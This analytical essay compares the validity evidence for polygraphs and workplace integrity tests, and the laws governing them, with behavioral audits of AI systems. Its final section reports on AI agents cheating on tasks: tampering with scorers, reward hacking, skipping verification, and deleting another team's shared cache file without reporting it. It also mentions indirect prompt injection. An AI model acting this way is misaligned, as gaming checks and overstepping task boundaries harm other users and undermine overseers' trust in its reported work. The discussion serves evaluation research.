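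Reliability could make these errors worse for the people a test misjudges. If one interviewer misjudges an honest applicant, the next may not, but a reliable test will reject the same honest person at one company after another. Reform may not help an applicant who has stolen, either, because the truthful answer to "did you ever steal?" stays the same. Someone who lied the first time and now tells the truth will get a worse score.

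Another problem was that most of the evidence came from the tests' publishers. They had conducted all five theft studies, and they or people working for them had produced most of the other research, which independent researchers had not replicated. Publishers kept their scoring methods secret and asked OTA not to cite unpublished studies. One report OTA had commissioned remained unavailable because it contained publishers' confidential information. The publishers argued, perhaps correctly, that disclosure could make the tests less effective and cut the revenue that paid for research. But the secrecy meant outsiders could not rule out that publishers had released only favorable results.

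In *Integrity Testing*, a reply in a security trade magazine, Jones, Arnold and Harris (1991) called OTA's study misleading and often inaccurate. Jones worked for London House and Harris for the Stanton Corporation, both of which published integrity tests. They argued that the agency had overlooked most of the research, underestimated the cost of employee theft, and held integrity tests to a higher standard than other hiring methods. The last complaint has some merit, because interviews and references also lead employers to reject good applicants. OTA answered that the label matters. A low arithmetic score rules a person out of some jobs, but no employer wants someone labeled dishonest by a scientific-looking test. Jones and colleagues also credited the study with finding that no better alternative exists, but OTA had attributed that opinion to one psychologist and did not accept that integrity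 tests necessarily make fewer errors than other methods.

Ones and colleagues, who had no ties to publishers, found the 1990 study "short and somewhat superficial" and preferred a more favorable report by an American Psychological Association task force. They also objected to the study's concern about false positives, because an employer with 10 jobs and 100 applicants must reject 90 people, most of them honest, with or without a test. Using any test that does better than chance will mean fewer thieves among the 10 people hired. This is a good argument about hiring, where the number of jobs is limited. But it doesn't help an honest person whom the test has labeled a risk, and it doesn't apply to an AI auditor who judges each system separately and could pass them all.

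### How a validity coefficient works

Researchers usually summarize a test's criterion validity in one number, the validity coefficient. This is the correlation between people's scores and a criterion, the outcome that the test is supposed to predict. To calculate it, a researcher expresses each person's score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, does the same for the outcome, multiplies the two numbers, and averages the products over all *n* people:

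*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *z*(score) × *z*(outcome)

The result is 1 if scores and outcomes rise together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. When both are simple yes-or-no results, as in the table above, the formula reduces to

*r* = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

where *a* and *b* are the dishonest and other employees who failed, and *c* and *d* are the dishonest and other employees who passed. For the largest theft study this gives

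*r* = (75 × 1,554 − 2,145 × 16) / √(2,220 × 1,570 × 91 × 3,699) ≈ 0.08

The coefficient of 0.08 is tiny partly because the base rate is low. If the same number of people had failed the test, including all 91, the coefficient would still have been only 0.13. Ones and colleagues therefore adjusted 122 such coefficients upward to estimate what they would have been if the studies had measured both honesty and the outcome on a continuous scale.

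A coefficient also doesn't show how many honest people a test fails or how many dishonest people it passes. Many of the studies that OTA reviewed reported only a coefficient, so OTA could not work out how many honest people had failed.

### What counts as dishonesty

The coefficient depends heavily on the criterion, and every available criterion has serious faults.

Detected theft is the outcome employers care about most, but it is rare and hard to establish. One study counted mishandling cash as stealing, although some of the employees may just have been careless. Another tested Salvation Army bell ringers and treated differences in the money they collected as evidence of theft, but OTA pointed out that some may have stood in less generous neighborhoods. Undetected theft can distort the observed correlation in either direction. If uncaught thieves score like caught ones, the true correlation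 is higher than the observed one, but if the thieves best at avoiding detection are also best at passing the test, the observed correlation could be too high.

Admissions are much easier to collect, and they produce much higher coefficients. In the analysis by Ones and colleagues, integrity tests correlated 0.58 with misconduct that people admitted, compared with 0.32 for misconduct measured in other ways, such as company records. (These averages, like the others from their analysis below, include corrections explained in the next part.) But the same person fills in the test and makes the admissions, often at about the same time, and someone who is frank on one form will probably be frank on the other. When employers gave overt tests to current employees, the correlation with admissions of general misconduct was 0.99 after correction. It would be astonishing for a questionnaire to predict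 behavior that well, so it is more likely that the test and the admissions were two versions of the same self-description.

OTA also noted that confessing to a theft is itself an honest act. If researchers can trust applicants' confessions, an employer could skip the test and ask applicants what they have stolen. Admissions still have some value, since Ones and colleagues cited research on juvenile delinquency in which admissions correlated about 0.50 with actual behavior.

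Some publishers validated their integrity tests against the polygraph. Fourteen such studies found correlations between 0.29 and 0.86, but nobody had shown that the polygraph was accurate enough for hiring. The two tests might have agreed because both were wrong about the same people, or because applicants who expected a polygraph examination confessed on the questionnaire first. AI audit vendors would run the same risk if they validated their tests against one another's.

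Other studies compared convicted felons with ordinary job applicants and found large differences in scores, up to two standard deviations. Such a difference does not show that a test can distinguish a clerk who pilfers from one who doesn't. Still others looked at a company's total losses. In one, losses fell most in the first two months after the company switched from polygraph screening to an integrity test. Unless turnover was extraordinary, most of the staff in those months had joined before the switch, so better hiring could not have caused the drop.

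Supervisors can rate every employee, which avoids the problem of rare events. But a rating of overall job performance is little evidence of honesty, and a supervisor who has seen an employee's test score may let it affect the rating. Few of the studies OTA examined made clear whether supervisors had seen the scores.

Publishers increasingly favored a broad criterion of "counterproductive" behavior, which includes absence, lateness and disciplinary trouble as well as theft. Such behavior is common enough to study, but its causes are often unclear. In a study of 169 hotel workers, 42 percent of those who passed the test eventually lost or left their jobs, and the records did not establish that dishonesty was the reason.

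Ones and colleagues looked separately at the most realistic studies, which tested applicants and later measured their behavior without relying on their own admissions. Overt tests in these studies correlated 0.39 with broad misconduct but only 0.13 with theft. Poor measurement of theft probably explains some of the difference, but even when the researchers assumed a very low reliability of 0.30 for the theft measures, the coefficient rose only to 0.20. They concluded that the tests measured something broader than a tendency to steal, probably conscientiousness. The results therefore did not support the construct validity that the tests' name and questions implied. An employer who bought a test full of questions about stealing may have got a fair measure of dependability but a poor measure of theft.

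### Correcting the coefficient

The figures in a meta-analysis are usually higher than those in the original studies, because researchers correct them for known sources of error. Two corrections matter most for integrity tests.

One statistical correction adjusts for unreliability in the criterion, which here is a supervisor's rating. Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, so even a perfect test could not match their ratings closely. To estimate how well the test would predict a perfectly reliable rating, researchers divide the observed correlation between test scores and ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability.

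Researchers also correct correlations for range restriction. An employer may have hired mainly people with good scores and dismissed some of the worst employees, so the remaining group's scores vary less than the original applicants' scores did. This makes the correlation lower than it would be in the full applicant pool. The correction uses the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations.

Ones and colleagues provide the numbers for a worked example. They had 23 coefficients from studies that tested a total of 6,674 applicants and later compared the scores with supervisors' ratings. The observed coefficients averaged 0.25. They took the reliability of such ratings to be 0.52 and found that scores in the groups studied varied, on average, 0.81 times as much as scores among applicants.

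- Unreliability: 0.25 / √0.52 = 0.35.
- Range restriction: with *U* = 1/0.81 = 1.23, the corrected figure is (1.23 × 0.35) / √[1 + (1.23² − 1) × 0.35²] = 0.42.

Their own result was 0.41, and the difference is probably due to rounding. The 0.41 figure became their best known, and they repeated it in the journal version of the analysis, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993).

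If half of the applicants pass and half turn out to be good employees, the uncorrected correlation of 0.25 between verdict and outcome means that the verdict is correct for about 63 percent of them. The corrected correlation of 0.41 raises that to about 71 percent. Both corrections are sound in principle, because an employer wants to know about real performance among all applicants. But the corrected correlation estimates something that no study observed, and its accuracy depends on the reliability and range figures used to calculate it. Many studies did not report these figures, so Ones and colleagues applied averages from those that did and from other research.

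Later work has undermined the range correction in particular. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined the evidence on hiring methods in general. They showed that the usual procedures for correcting range restriction in meta-analyses were often inappropriate, according to a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Their re-analysis changed the ranking of hiring methods. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for industrial psychologists, reports that structured interviews may now rank above tests of cognitive ability, the longtime favorite. Without the range correction, the final estimate in the worked example would be 0.35.

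### The two meta-analyses

Ones and colleagues said they began as skeptics. They contacted test publishers and authors about all 43 integrity tests that an earlier review had listed as in use, and assembled 665 coefficients covering 576,464 data points. They concluded that the tests had positive validity across jobs and settings, though its size varied.

In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) responded to concerns that research on integrity tests lacked rigor and relied heavily on test publishers' unpublished data. They included only studies that met professional standards for validating tests and concerned individual workers' behavior. This left 104 studies with 134 independent samples. Test publishers had written roughly half of the studies.

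| Outcome | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Counterproductive behavior, all measures | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Counterproductive behavior, self-reported | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Counterproductive behavior, measured in other ways | 0.32 | 0.11 (reports by others), 0.15 (employee records) |

The earlier figures correct for both unreliability and range restriction, while the later ones correct only for unreliability. This slightly exaggerates the difference between them. When Van Iddekinge and colleagues added an illustrative correction for range restriction, their figure for job performance rose only from 0.15 to 0.18. Even before any correction, the average for job performance was 0.12 in the later analysis, compared with 0.19 to 0.22 in the earlier one, depending on whether the studies measured performance after the test or at the same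 time.

The two teams agree that the criterion is important. Both found much higher coefficients for self-reported misconduct than for misconduct that someone else had recorded. Either analysis therefore contains a high figure that a publisher could advertise and a low one that a critic could cite.

### Studies by publishers

In the 2012 analysis, integrity tests had a corrected correlation with job performance of 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by other authors. This difference was the analysis's most contentious result.

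The gap suggests that publishers' studies were biased, or that publishers held back disappointing ones. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt rejected that inference in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012), arguing that other explanations were possible and even likely. Their objection is reasonable because publishers may have studied different tests or jobs than academics did, and a simple comparison of averages cannot separate the effects of those differences from bias. But a gap this large in favor of the seller is a good reason to want independent studies, even if nobody can prove what caused it.

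The earlier analysis cannot settle the matter. Ones and colleagues had checked whether published studies gave different results from unpublished ones and found almost no difference. That check could not detect an influence common to both groups, and publishers' own researchers had produced much of the published work too. The team also depended on the publishers for information. Some had sent only computer printouts, and when the two coders disagreed about a study's details, the team asked the publisher, whose answer settled 64 of 73 disagreements. None of this suggests that anyone acted improperly, but the evidence still depended on the publishers even though the three researchers were independent.

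In their 2012 reply, Ones and colleagues also objected that the new analysis used only part of the available evidence, included some scales that were not integrity tests, and handled range restriction badly. They added that it had not examined the influences on validity together, which their own analysis had done. Without that step, a difference that seems to come from one feature of the studies may come from another.

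The publishers replied separately in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012). The group included all three people who wrote the 1991 attack on the OTA study. They stressed that the new analysis had confirmed a meaningful relationship between the tests and counterproductive behavior, which the tests are mainly meant to predict. They complained that the analysis contained coding errors and excluded laboratory studies, comparisons of contrasting groups, and studies of company losses. They also said that employers normally combine integrity tests with other methods, so the value of a test on its own is only part of what matters.

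Van Iddekinge and colleagues defended their choices in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012). Only about 30 percent of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their criteria. Some of the excluded types of study gave suspiciously high results, including corrected coefficients of up to 0.80 in studies that used the polygraph as the criterion. They maintained that the changes their critics wanted would make little or no difference to the conclusions. They also described their efforts to get studies and other information from both groups of critics.

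The exclusions seem reasonable, given the weakness of those designs. In *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, Sackett and Schmitt (2012) compared the two analyses on only the most relevant studies, which tested applicants, followed them over time, and did not rely on self-reports. They judged that the lower figures were unlikely to be due to the stricter exclusion rules, the more modest corrections, or chance variation in which studies each team had.

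Sackett and Schmitt could not identify the cause of the disagreement because neither team had documented every coefficient it used. They asked for more detailed reporting and better information sharing between the people who produce validity studies and the people who pool them. Until that happened, employers who wanted to know whether integrity tests work had two conflicting averages and could not trace the difference to the underlying studies.

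## What limits did the law place on polygraphs and integrity tests?

American law limited both tests while researchers were still arguing about their accuracy. Congress barred most private employers from using the polygraph, and most courts refused to admit its results. Federal agencies asked employers for evidence of validity when a hiring test excluded one group more than another.

### The 1988 ban and its exemptions

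The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* binds any employer "engaged in or affecting commerce," which includes nearly every private business. The act forbids these employers to require, request or suggest that an employee or applicant take a lie detector test. They also may not use or ask about the results of a test that somebody else gave, or punish anyone for refusing to take a test.

The act defines a lie detector as a polygraph, a voice stress analyzer or any similar mechanical or electrical device used to judge someone's honesty. The definition does not depend on accuracy, so even an excellent validation study would not exempt an employer from the law.

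The largest exemption is for government. The U.S. Code's *Exemptions* (2024) excludes federal, state and local governments as employers from the act and allows the federal government to test certain defense contractors' staff. The act therefore did not limit screening for spies, although five years earlier the Office of Technology Assessment had found hardly any research on screening.

Two kinds of private business may give polygraph tests to job applicants. Firms that supply armored car crews, alarm installers or guards may test people who would protect important facilities or valuables, and firms that make or dispense controlled drugs may test people who would have direct access to the drugs. The exemptions depend on the job as well as the industry, so an armored car company cannot test an applicant for an accounting job.

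Any other private employer may use a polygraph only to investigate a specific loss, such as a theft, and only on current employees. The employee must have had access to the missing property, and the employer must reasonably suspect the employee of involvement. Before the test, the employer must give the employee a signed statement describing the incident and the grounds for suspicion. If cash disappears from a safe, for example, a store may not test its whole staff, or even everyone who knows the combination, because it needs grounds for suspicion beyond access.

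Even when the act allows a polygraph test, an employer investigating a theft may not dismiss or discipline someone because of the chart, or for refusing the test, "without additional supporting evidence." Security and drug firms may not reject an applicant solely because of the result. The person tested can see the questions in advance and stop at any time. Examiners may not ask about religion, politics or sexual behavior, must spend at least 90 minutes on each test, and may give no more than five tests a day. They also need a bond or liability insurance, plus a license where the state requires one. The act does not require them to have a record of accuracy, so an examiner could follow every rule and still be wrong about half of the people tested.

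The exemption for theft investigations fits the scientific evidence fairly well, because it limits testing to specific incidents and requires reasonable suspicion, which raises the base rate of guilt among those tested. The exemptions for guards and drug handlers fit badly, because they allow employers to screen applicants, the use for which the evidence was weakest. Congress understandably worried about dishonest guards and pharmacy workers, but the higher stakes in these jobs do not make the tests more accurate.

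### Employers turn to questionnaires

The act did not cover integrity tests because they are not mechanical or electrical devices. FindLaw's *Personality Testing in Employment*, a guide by two lawyers who defend employers, gives estimates for the use of both kinds of test. Before the ban, 70 to 80 percent of the four million polygraph tests given each year, or roughly three million, were for hiring. By 1990, employers were giving up to five million integrity tests a year. If these figures are roughly right, employers were soon giving more integrity tests each year than they had given polygraph tests for hiring.

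Congress had defined the banned product by its technology, so employers could switch to another product that made the same claim about people's honesty. Massachusetts closed that gap with a law forbidding any written technique that provides a diagnostic opinion of honesty. The FindLaw guide argues that this wording is broad enough to threaten application forms, reference checks and structured interviews. That objection comes from employers' lawyers, but the difficulty is real, since almost any hiring method involves some judgment of honesty.

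Rhode Island allowed integrity tests but did not let employers make them the "primary basis" of a decision. This rule resembles the federal requirement that a polygraph chart have supporting evidence, but it is probably harder to enforce, because an employer who rejects everyone below a certain score can usually cite something from the interview as another reason.

### When an employer needs evidence

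Federal civil rights law also limited hiring tests. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held them unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

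Seven years later, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which describe the evidence an employer needs to defend such a test. An employer needs this evidence only if its hiring process has an "adverse impact" on a race, sex or ethnic group. The agencies generally presume an adverse impact when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, and the employer should expect to justify its methods. If it hires 50 of the women, the ratio is 83 percent, and the agencies usually won't ask for this evidence.

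The Guidelines accept three kinds of validity study: criterion-related, construct and content. Criterion-related and construct studies must tie the test result to success in the job. A content study must show that the test is a representative sample of the work, like a typing test for a typist. The FindLaw guide notes that content studies rarely suit personality tests, which do not measure a skill. That leaves the other two kinds of study for integrity tests, but researchers have disputed both the criterion validity and the construct validity of these tests.

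The evidence also has to match how the employer uses the test. A study that supports a pass mark may not support ranking applicants by score. An employer may rely on a study done elsewhere if the employees in it did substantially the same work and no other difference in the employer's situation is likely to change the result much. An AI audit vendor that had validated its tests on customer service chatbots would face a similar question about whether that validation applies to a coding agent.

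Under the Guidelines, an employer also may not treat the reputation of a test, its author or its publisher as evidence of validity. The same applies to the test's name, "all forms of promotional literature," figures on how widely others use the test, testimonials, and the credentials of sellers and consultants. Professional supervision is welcome but cannot replace documented evidence. By this standard, an AI audit vendor could not establish validity by citing famous clients and a respected founder and calling its test a "deception evaluation."

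These duties fall on the employer, not the test's publisher. Publishers face pressure only from customers who might have to defend the test in court. That may work tolerably well in hiring, because employers have their own reasons to want a test that predicts who will steal. An AI developer that needs a favorable audit to sell its product has less reason to insist on a test that finds problems.

Another weakness of the main federal rule requiring evidence of validity was that it hardly ever applied to integrity tests. When the FindLaw guide appeared, neither the EEOC nor any state agency had ever determined that an integrity test had an adverse impact. The guide guesses that people had brought fewer than 50 challenges against the millions of tests given. It counts this in the tests' favor, and equal treatment of different groups is a merit. But a test that rejected half of all applicants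 at random would have no adverse impact either, so an employer could use it for years without having to show that it measured anything.

### The Guidelines in 2026

The Guidelines mattered because courts had long treated their methods as the accepted way to defend a test, although they never had the force of a statute. The EEOC (2026) notes in its regulatory plan that it can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The government is now withdrawing its support for the Guidelines.

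On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which concludes that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. The Office argues that holding employers liable for unequal results, whatever their likely intent, pressures them to make decisions based on race. In its view, aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumptively related to the job, and an employer need only show that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Office also objects to the paperwork the Guidelines require, and counts 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study.

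The complaint about the burden on small employers is fair. But the Office of Legal Counsel's argument is about how much the law may demand of employers, and it does not propose another way to find out whether a test predicts anything. It cites, as an example of excessive detail, the requirement to record any statistical adjustment for unreliable measures or a restricted range of scores. Without that record, a reader cannot tell a corrected coefficient from an observed one.

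The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still lose cases over unequal results, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Even so, other agencies soon acted on it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for federal hiring, removed the Guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement that selection methods be professionally developed and job-related. The change took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

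The EEOC plans to go further and withdraw the Guidelines' interpretive parts. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that the commission projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. A separate proposal would end the Guidelines' recordkeeping requirements. The commission has sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but it does not appear to have published a final rule by early December. Title VII would still require employers to justify a test that a plaintiff successfully challenges. According to the National Law Review article, nobody knows whether courts will keep using the Guidelines' methods to judge that justification.

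### Polygraph results in court

Courts ruled on lie detection long before Congress did. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder had passed an early test based on blood pressure, and he wanted his examiner to testify. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the testimony was inadmissible because scientific evidence must come from a principle with "general acceptance" in its field. It looked for that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. The choice of field matters because a court that had asked only lie detector examiners would probably have found general acceptance.

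The Supreme Court replaced this rule for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. Federal judges now have to decide for themselves whether a method is scientifically valid. The Court suggested five things to consider:

- whether people can test the method, and have done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
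- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards govern how practitioners apply it
- whether it has general acceptance

The Court called the inquiry flexible and set no maximum error rate. Some states, including New York, still follow *Frye*.

The polygraph's main difficulty under *Daubert* is its error rate, because a rate measured on mock crimes does not show how often the test is wrong about actual defendants.

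Five years later, *United States v. Scheffer* (1998) tested whether a court may exclude all polygraph evidence. Edward Scheffer, an airman who worked as an informant on drug cases, gave a urine sample that tested positive for methamphetamine. Before the result came back, an Air Force examiner gave him a polygraph test and saw no sign of deception when he denied using drugs. Military rules ban polygraph evidence, so the court-martial never heard about the test. Scheffer argued that the ban violated his constitutional right to present a defense.

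The Supreme Court upheld the ban by eight votes to one. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined on this point by seven other justices, wrote that there was "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable," and cited accuracy estimates ranging from 87 percent down to about 50 percent. Only three of the seven also joined his argument that the polygraph would intrude on the jury's task of deciding who is telling the truth. The other four, in an opinion by Anthony Kennedy, rejected that argument and doubted that a total ban was wise. They also noted that the government called the polygraph inaccurate in court while relying on it for vital security decisions. John Paul Stevens, the lone dissenter, thought the polygraph compared well with other kinds of expert evidence that juries hear.

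Thomas replied that the government's other uses of the polygraph had less severe consequences than a criminal trial. This is doubtful, at least for screening, because a spy who passes the test can keep access to secrets. The decision allowed rule makers to exclude polygraph evidence but did not require any court to do so. New Mexico, for example, generally admits the results.

In both *Frye* and *Scheffer*, the defendant had passed the test and wanted to use the result as evidence. The courts refused, which kept a favorable result of unknown accuracy from reassuring a jury, whereas the 1988 act mainly protects people who might fail. Of all the rules about lie detection, this exclusion is the closest to what a regulator would need when a developer presents a clean audit.

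### The Energy Department's partial retreat

The Energy Department's polygraph program shows how far a negative scientific review can change policy when no law requires a test to be accurate. The Congressional Research Service describes the program's history in *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The department began screening about 800 people in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. The 1988 act allowed this because it lets the federal government test contractors in atomic energy defense work. Congress twice ordered the department to test more people, but in 2001 it told the department to design a new program that took account of the National Research Council's review, which was then under way.

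In April 2003, despite the review's conclusion, the department proposed to keep its program. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham argued that this was compatible with the findings because a failed test would only trigger further investigation, and no one would lose a job over the result alone. That partly addresses the council's concern about loyal employees who fail, but not the problem of spies who pass. Senator Jeff Bingaman raised both problems and warned that a false sense of confidence "can be the real danger to national security."

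In September 2003 the department's deputy secretary recommended reducing the number of people subject to screening from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500. The final rule, in October 2006, ended screening without a "specific cause," and the department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people the following year. The rule also required audio and video recordings of every examination.

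That is a reduction of about nine tenths. But the list of causes included random selection and assignment to work for which another agency required the test. Neither gives reason to suspect the employee, so spies would be as rare among these people as in the old program. In defending random tests, the department quoted the council's remark that polygraph screening might deter security violations, although that remark concerned the test's utility, not its accuracy.

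Other agencies did not go even this far. In 2008 the Pentagon increased its counterintelligence screening and, for the first time, hired outside contractors to give the tests.

### Who bears each kind of error

Apart from excluding passed tests from court, these laws mostly protect the person who takes the test. That made sense for the polygraph, because an innocent person could lose a job or a reputation over a false positive. Errors in an AI audit harm different people.

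| | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a missed problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Polygraph screening for spies** | Loyal employees | The agency and the public |
| **Integrity test** | Honest applicants | The employer, and sometimes customers and coworkers |
| **Behavioral audit of an AI system** | The developer, and people who would have benefited from the system | Users, and others whom the system affects |

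A developer whose system wrongly fails an audit loses time and sales, and users may have to wait for something useful. But the developer knows about the failure immediately and can pay for more tests or contest the result. People harmed by a flaw that the audit missed are in a much weaker position. They usually had no say in choosing the auditor, and they may never learn that anyone tested the system. They may not even be customers, for example if a coding agent uses the credentials of its user's colleague without permission.

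Some of the polygraph rules would therefore need to be reversed to protect the right people. The 1988 act stops employers from dismissing someone solely for failing a test, so the AI equivalent would stop developers from releasing a system solely because it passed an audit. The act's ban on most private screening is less suitable for AI audits. It spared applicants a bad test, but a ban on behavioral audits would leave third parties with less information about systems that developers could release anyway. The Guidelines' evidence requirement would carry over more easily, but it should apply whenever people rely on the audit for their safety, not only when the results differ between groups.

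Hiring law does protect third parties in one way. In most states, a person robbed or assaulted by an employee can sue the employer for negligent hiring, arguing that a reasonable investigation would have revealed the danger. The FindLaw guide, like some test publishers, recommends integrity tests as a defense against such claims. This gives employers a reason to keep test results on file whether or not the test works, although the test helps potential victims only if it identifies dangerous employees. An AI developer worried about lawsuits could likewise want an audit report whether or not the audit is any good.

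## Do behavioral tests of AI systems measure what their reports claim?

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how leading AI models perform on 17 safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

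An audit vendor with a result like Astra's could justifiably report that "this agent does not cheat on tasks" only if the vendor and the reader meant the same thing by cheating, the scenarios resembled the work the agent will do, the scoring was correct, and the agent could have cheated but didn't. Gray Swan does not make this claim, but a hurried reader could easily infer it from the score.

### From scenario to claim

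Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, where software teams keep files for reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A customer worried about damage to shared systems would want to know about this, but one worried about faked results might not call it cheating, since the agent did free up the space.

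Other testers define cheating differently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, counts going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit, so its results depend on how the evaluators wrote the rules. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counts skipping a verification step, which many people would call laziness. (Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.) In 72 percent of the episodes Thaman found, the model had written out a rationale. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, this suggests that models often treat such exploits as legitimate problem-solving. Readers who take "cheating" to mean deliberate dishonesty may therefore misunderstand many of these cases.

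Even with an agreed definition, the result depends on the choice of scenarios. Gray Swan's score is a simple average of the cheating rates *p* in its 25 scenarios:

score = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₂₅) / 25

A customer's own rate depends on how often each kind of situation comes up. If *w*₁ is the share of the customer's tasks that resemble the first scenario, and so on, then

customer's rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₂₅*p*₂₅

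An agent that cheated in 20 percent of runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8 percent. A customer who used it mainly for tasks like that one would see a rate close to 20 percent. That customer would do better with an agent that cheated 5 percent of the time in every scenario, although that agent would rank lower. Gray Swan publishes results for each of the test's 11 environments, so a buyer can check whether cheating is concentrated in some of them. The calculation also assumes that every task resembles one of the scenarios, which is unlikely.

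Gray Swan keeps its test scenarios private so that they stay out of models' training data. This is a good reason, because a model trained on the scenarios might behave well only in those. But the secrecy makes it harder for buyers to judge whether the scenarios represent ordinary work. Publishers of integrity tests defended their secret scoring methods with a similar argument.

Someone then has to decide which runs contain cheating. The UK AI Security Institute had an AI model read each run. To estimate how many cases the model missed, the institute checked it against cases people had identified by hand, and it treats its results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, searched old evaluation logs with an automated tool and had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported. This review removes false alarms but does not find cases the tool missed. NIST therefore describes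 its figures as detections by its current tool, not as an "absolute claim about the behavior of any model."

A judge's errors distort high and low scores differently. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of cheating and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest runs. An agent that never cheats would score 2 percent, and one that cheats in half its runs would score 41 percent. Astra's score of 0.8 percent means that the judge wrongly flagged few of its runs at most, but the score doesn't show how many cases of cheating the judge missed. If more capable agents cheat in ways that are harder to notice, the judge would understate their cheating the most.

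Finally, an agent may behave well because it is incompetent. Li and colleagues found an example while auditing BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. A fair model should not change its answers when a question swaps one demographic group for another, and the model they tested, Qwen-2.5-7B, never changed them. But it got only 34 percent of the original three-option questions right, about what guessing would produce, so it could have been perfectly fair or just guessing. A vendor testing for cheating could check for this problem by telling the agent to take the shortcut. If the agent still fails to take it, its clean runs are no evidence of restraint. Incompetence probably doesn't explain the best scores on Gray Swan's test, which belong to recent models from two leading developers.

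### Narrow and broad claims

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor," it means that the model scored better on a set of tests. The safety claim is much broader than the test result. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) set out a framework for deciding how much evidence is needed to infer such a claim from test results. They argue that validity depends on the claim as well as the test, and quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

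The framework starts with the object of the claim. It may be a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on questions from a certain textbook, or a construct, an abstract property such as mathematical reasoning. The evaluator then compares this object with what the test measured:

- If they are the same, the main requirements are external validity and *content validity*, which means that the test covers all the relevant cases.
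- If the claim concerns a different criterion, the evaluator also needs evidence that the test predicts it.
- If the claim concerns a construct, or depends on one to connect the test to its conclusion, construct validity becomes essential. Scores should agree with other tests of the same property, should not follow unrelated properties, and should reflect the parts that make up the property.

Salaudeen and colleagues add *consequential validity*, which concerns the effects of using the test. For instance, a developer may train a model to do well on a test without making the model better in general.

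Their main example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer such questions. It is weaker evidence about science questions in other formats, and much weaker evidence of general reasoning. They see no need to discard a poor measure of reasoning, because it can still support a narrower claim.

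The same approach separates three claims that a vendor might make about cheating:

| Claim | Object of the claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent cheated in 0.8 percent of runs in our scenarios" | The criterion measured | Correct scoring and enough runs |
| "The agent rarely cheats on office tasks" | A different criterion | Representative scenarios, and a comparison with cheating in real office work |
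| "The agent is honest" | A construct | An account of how honesty shows in behavior, and agreement with other tests of honesty |

The still broader claim that an agent is "safe" would conflict with Gray Swan's own results. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, but Faisal reports that they were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. A buyer who saw only one of these tests would misjudge how the developers compare overall.

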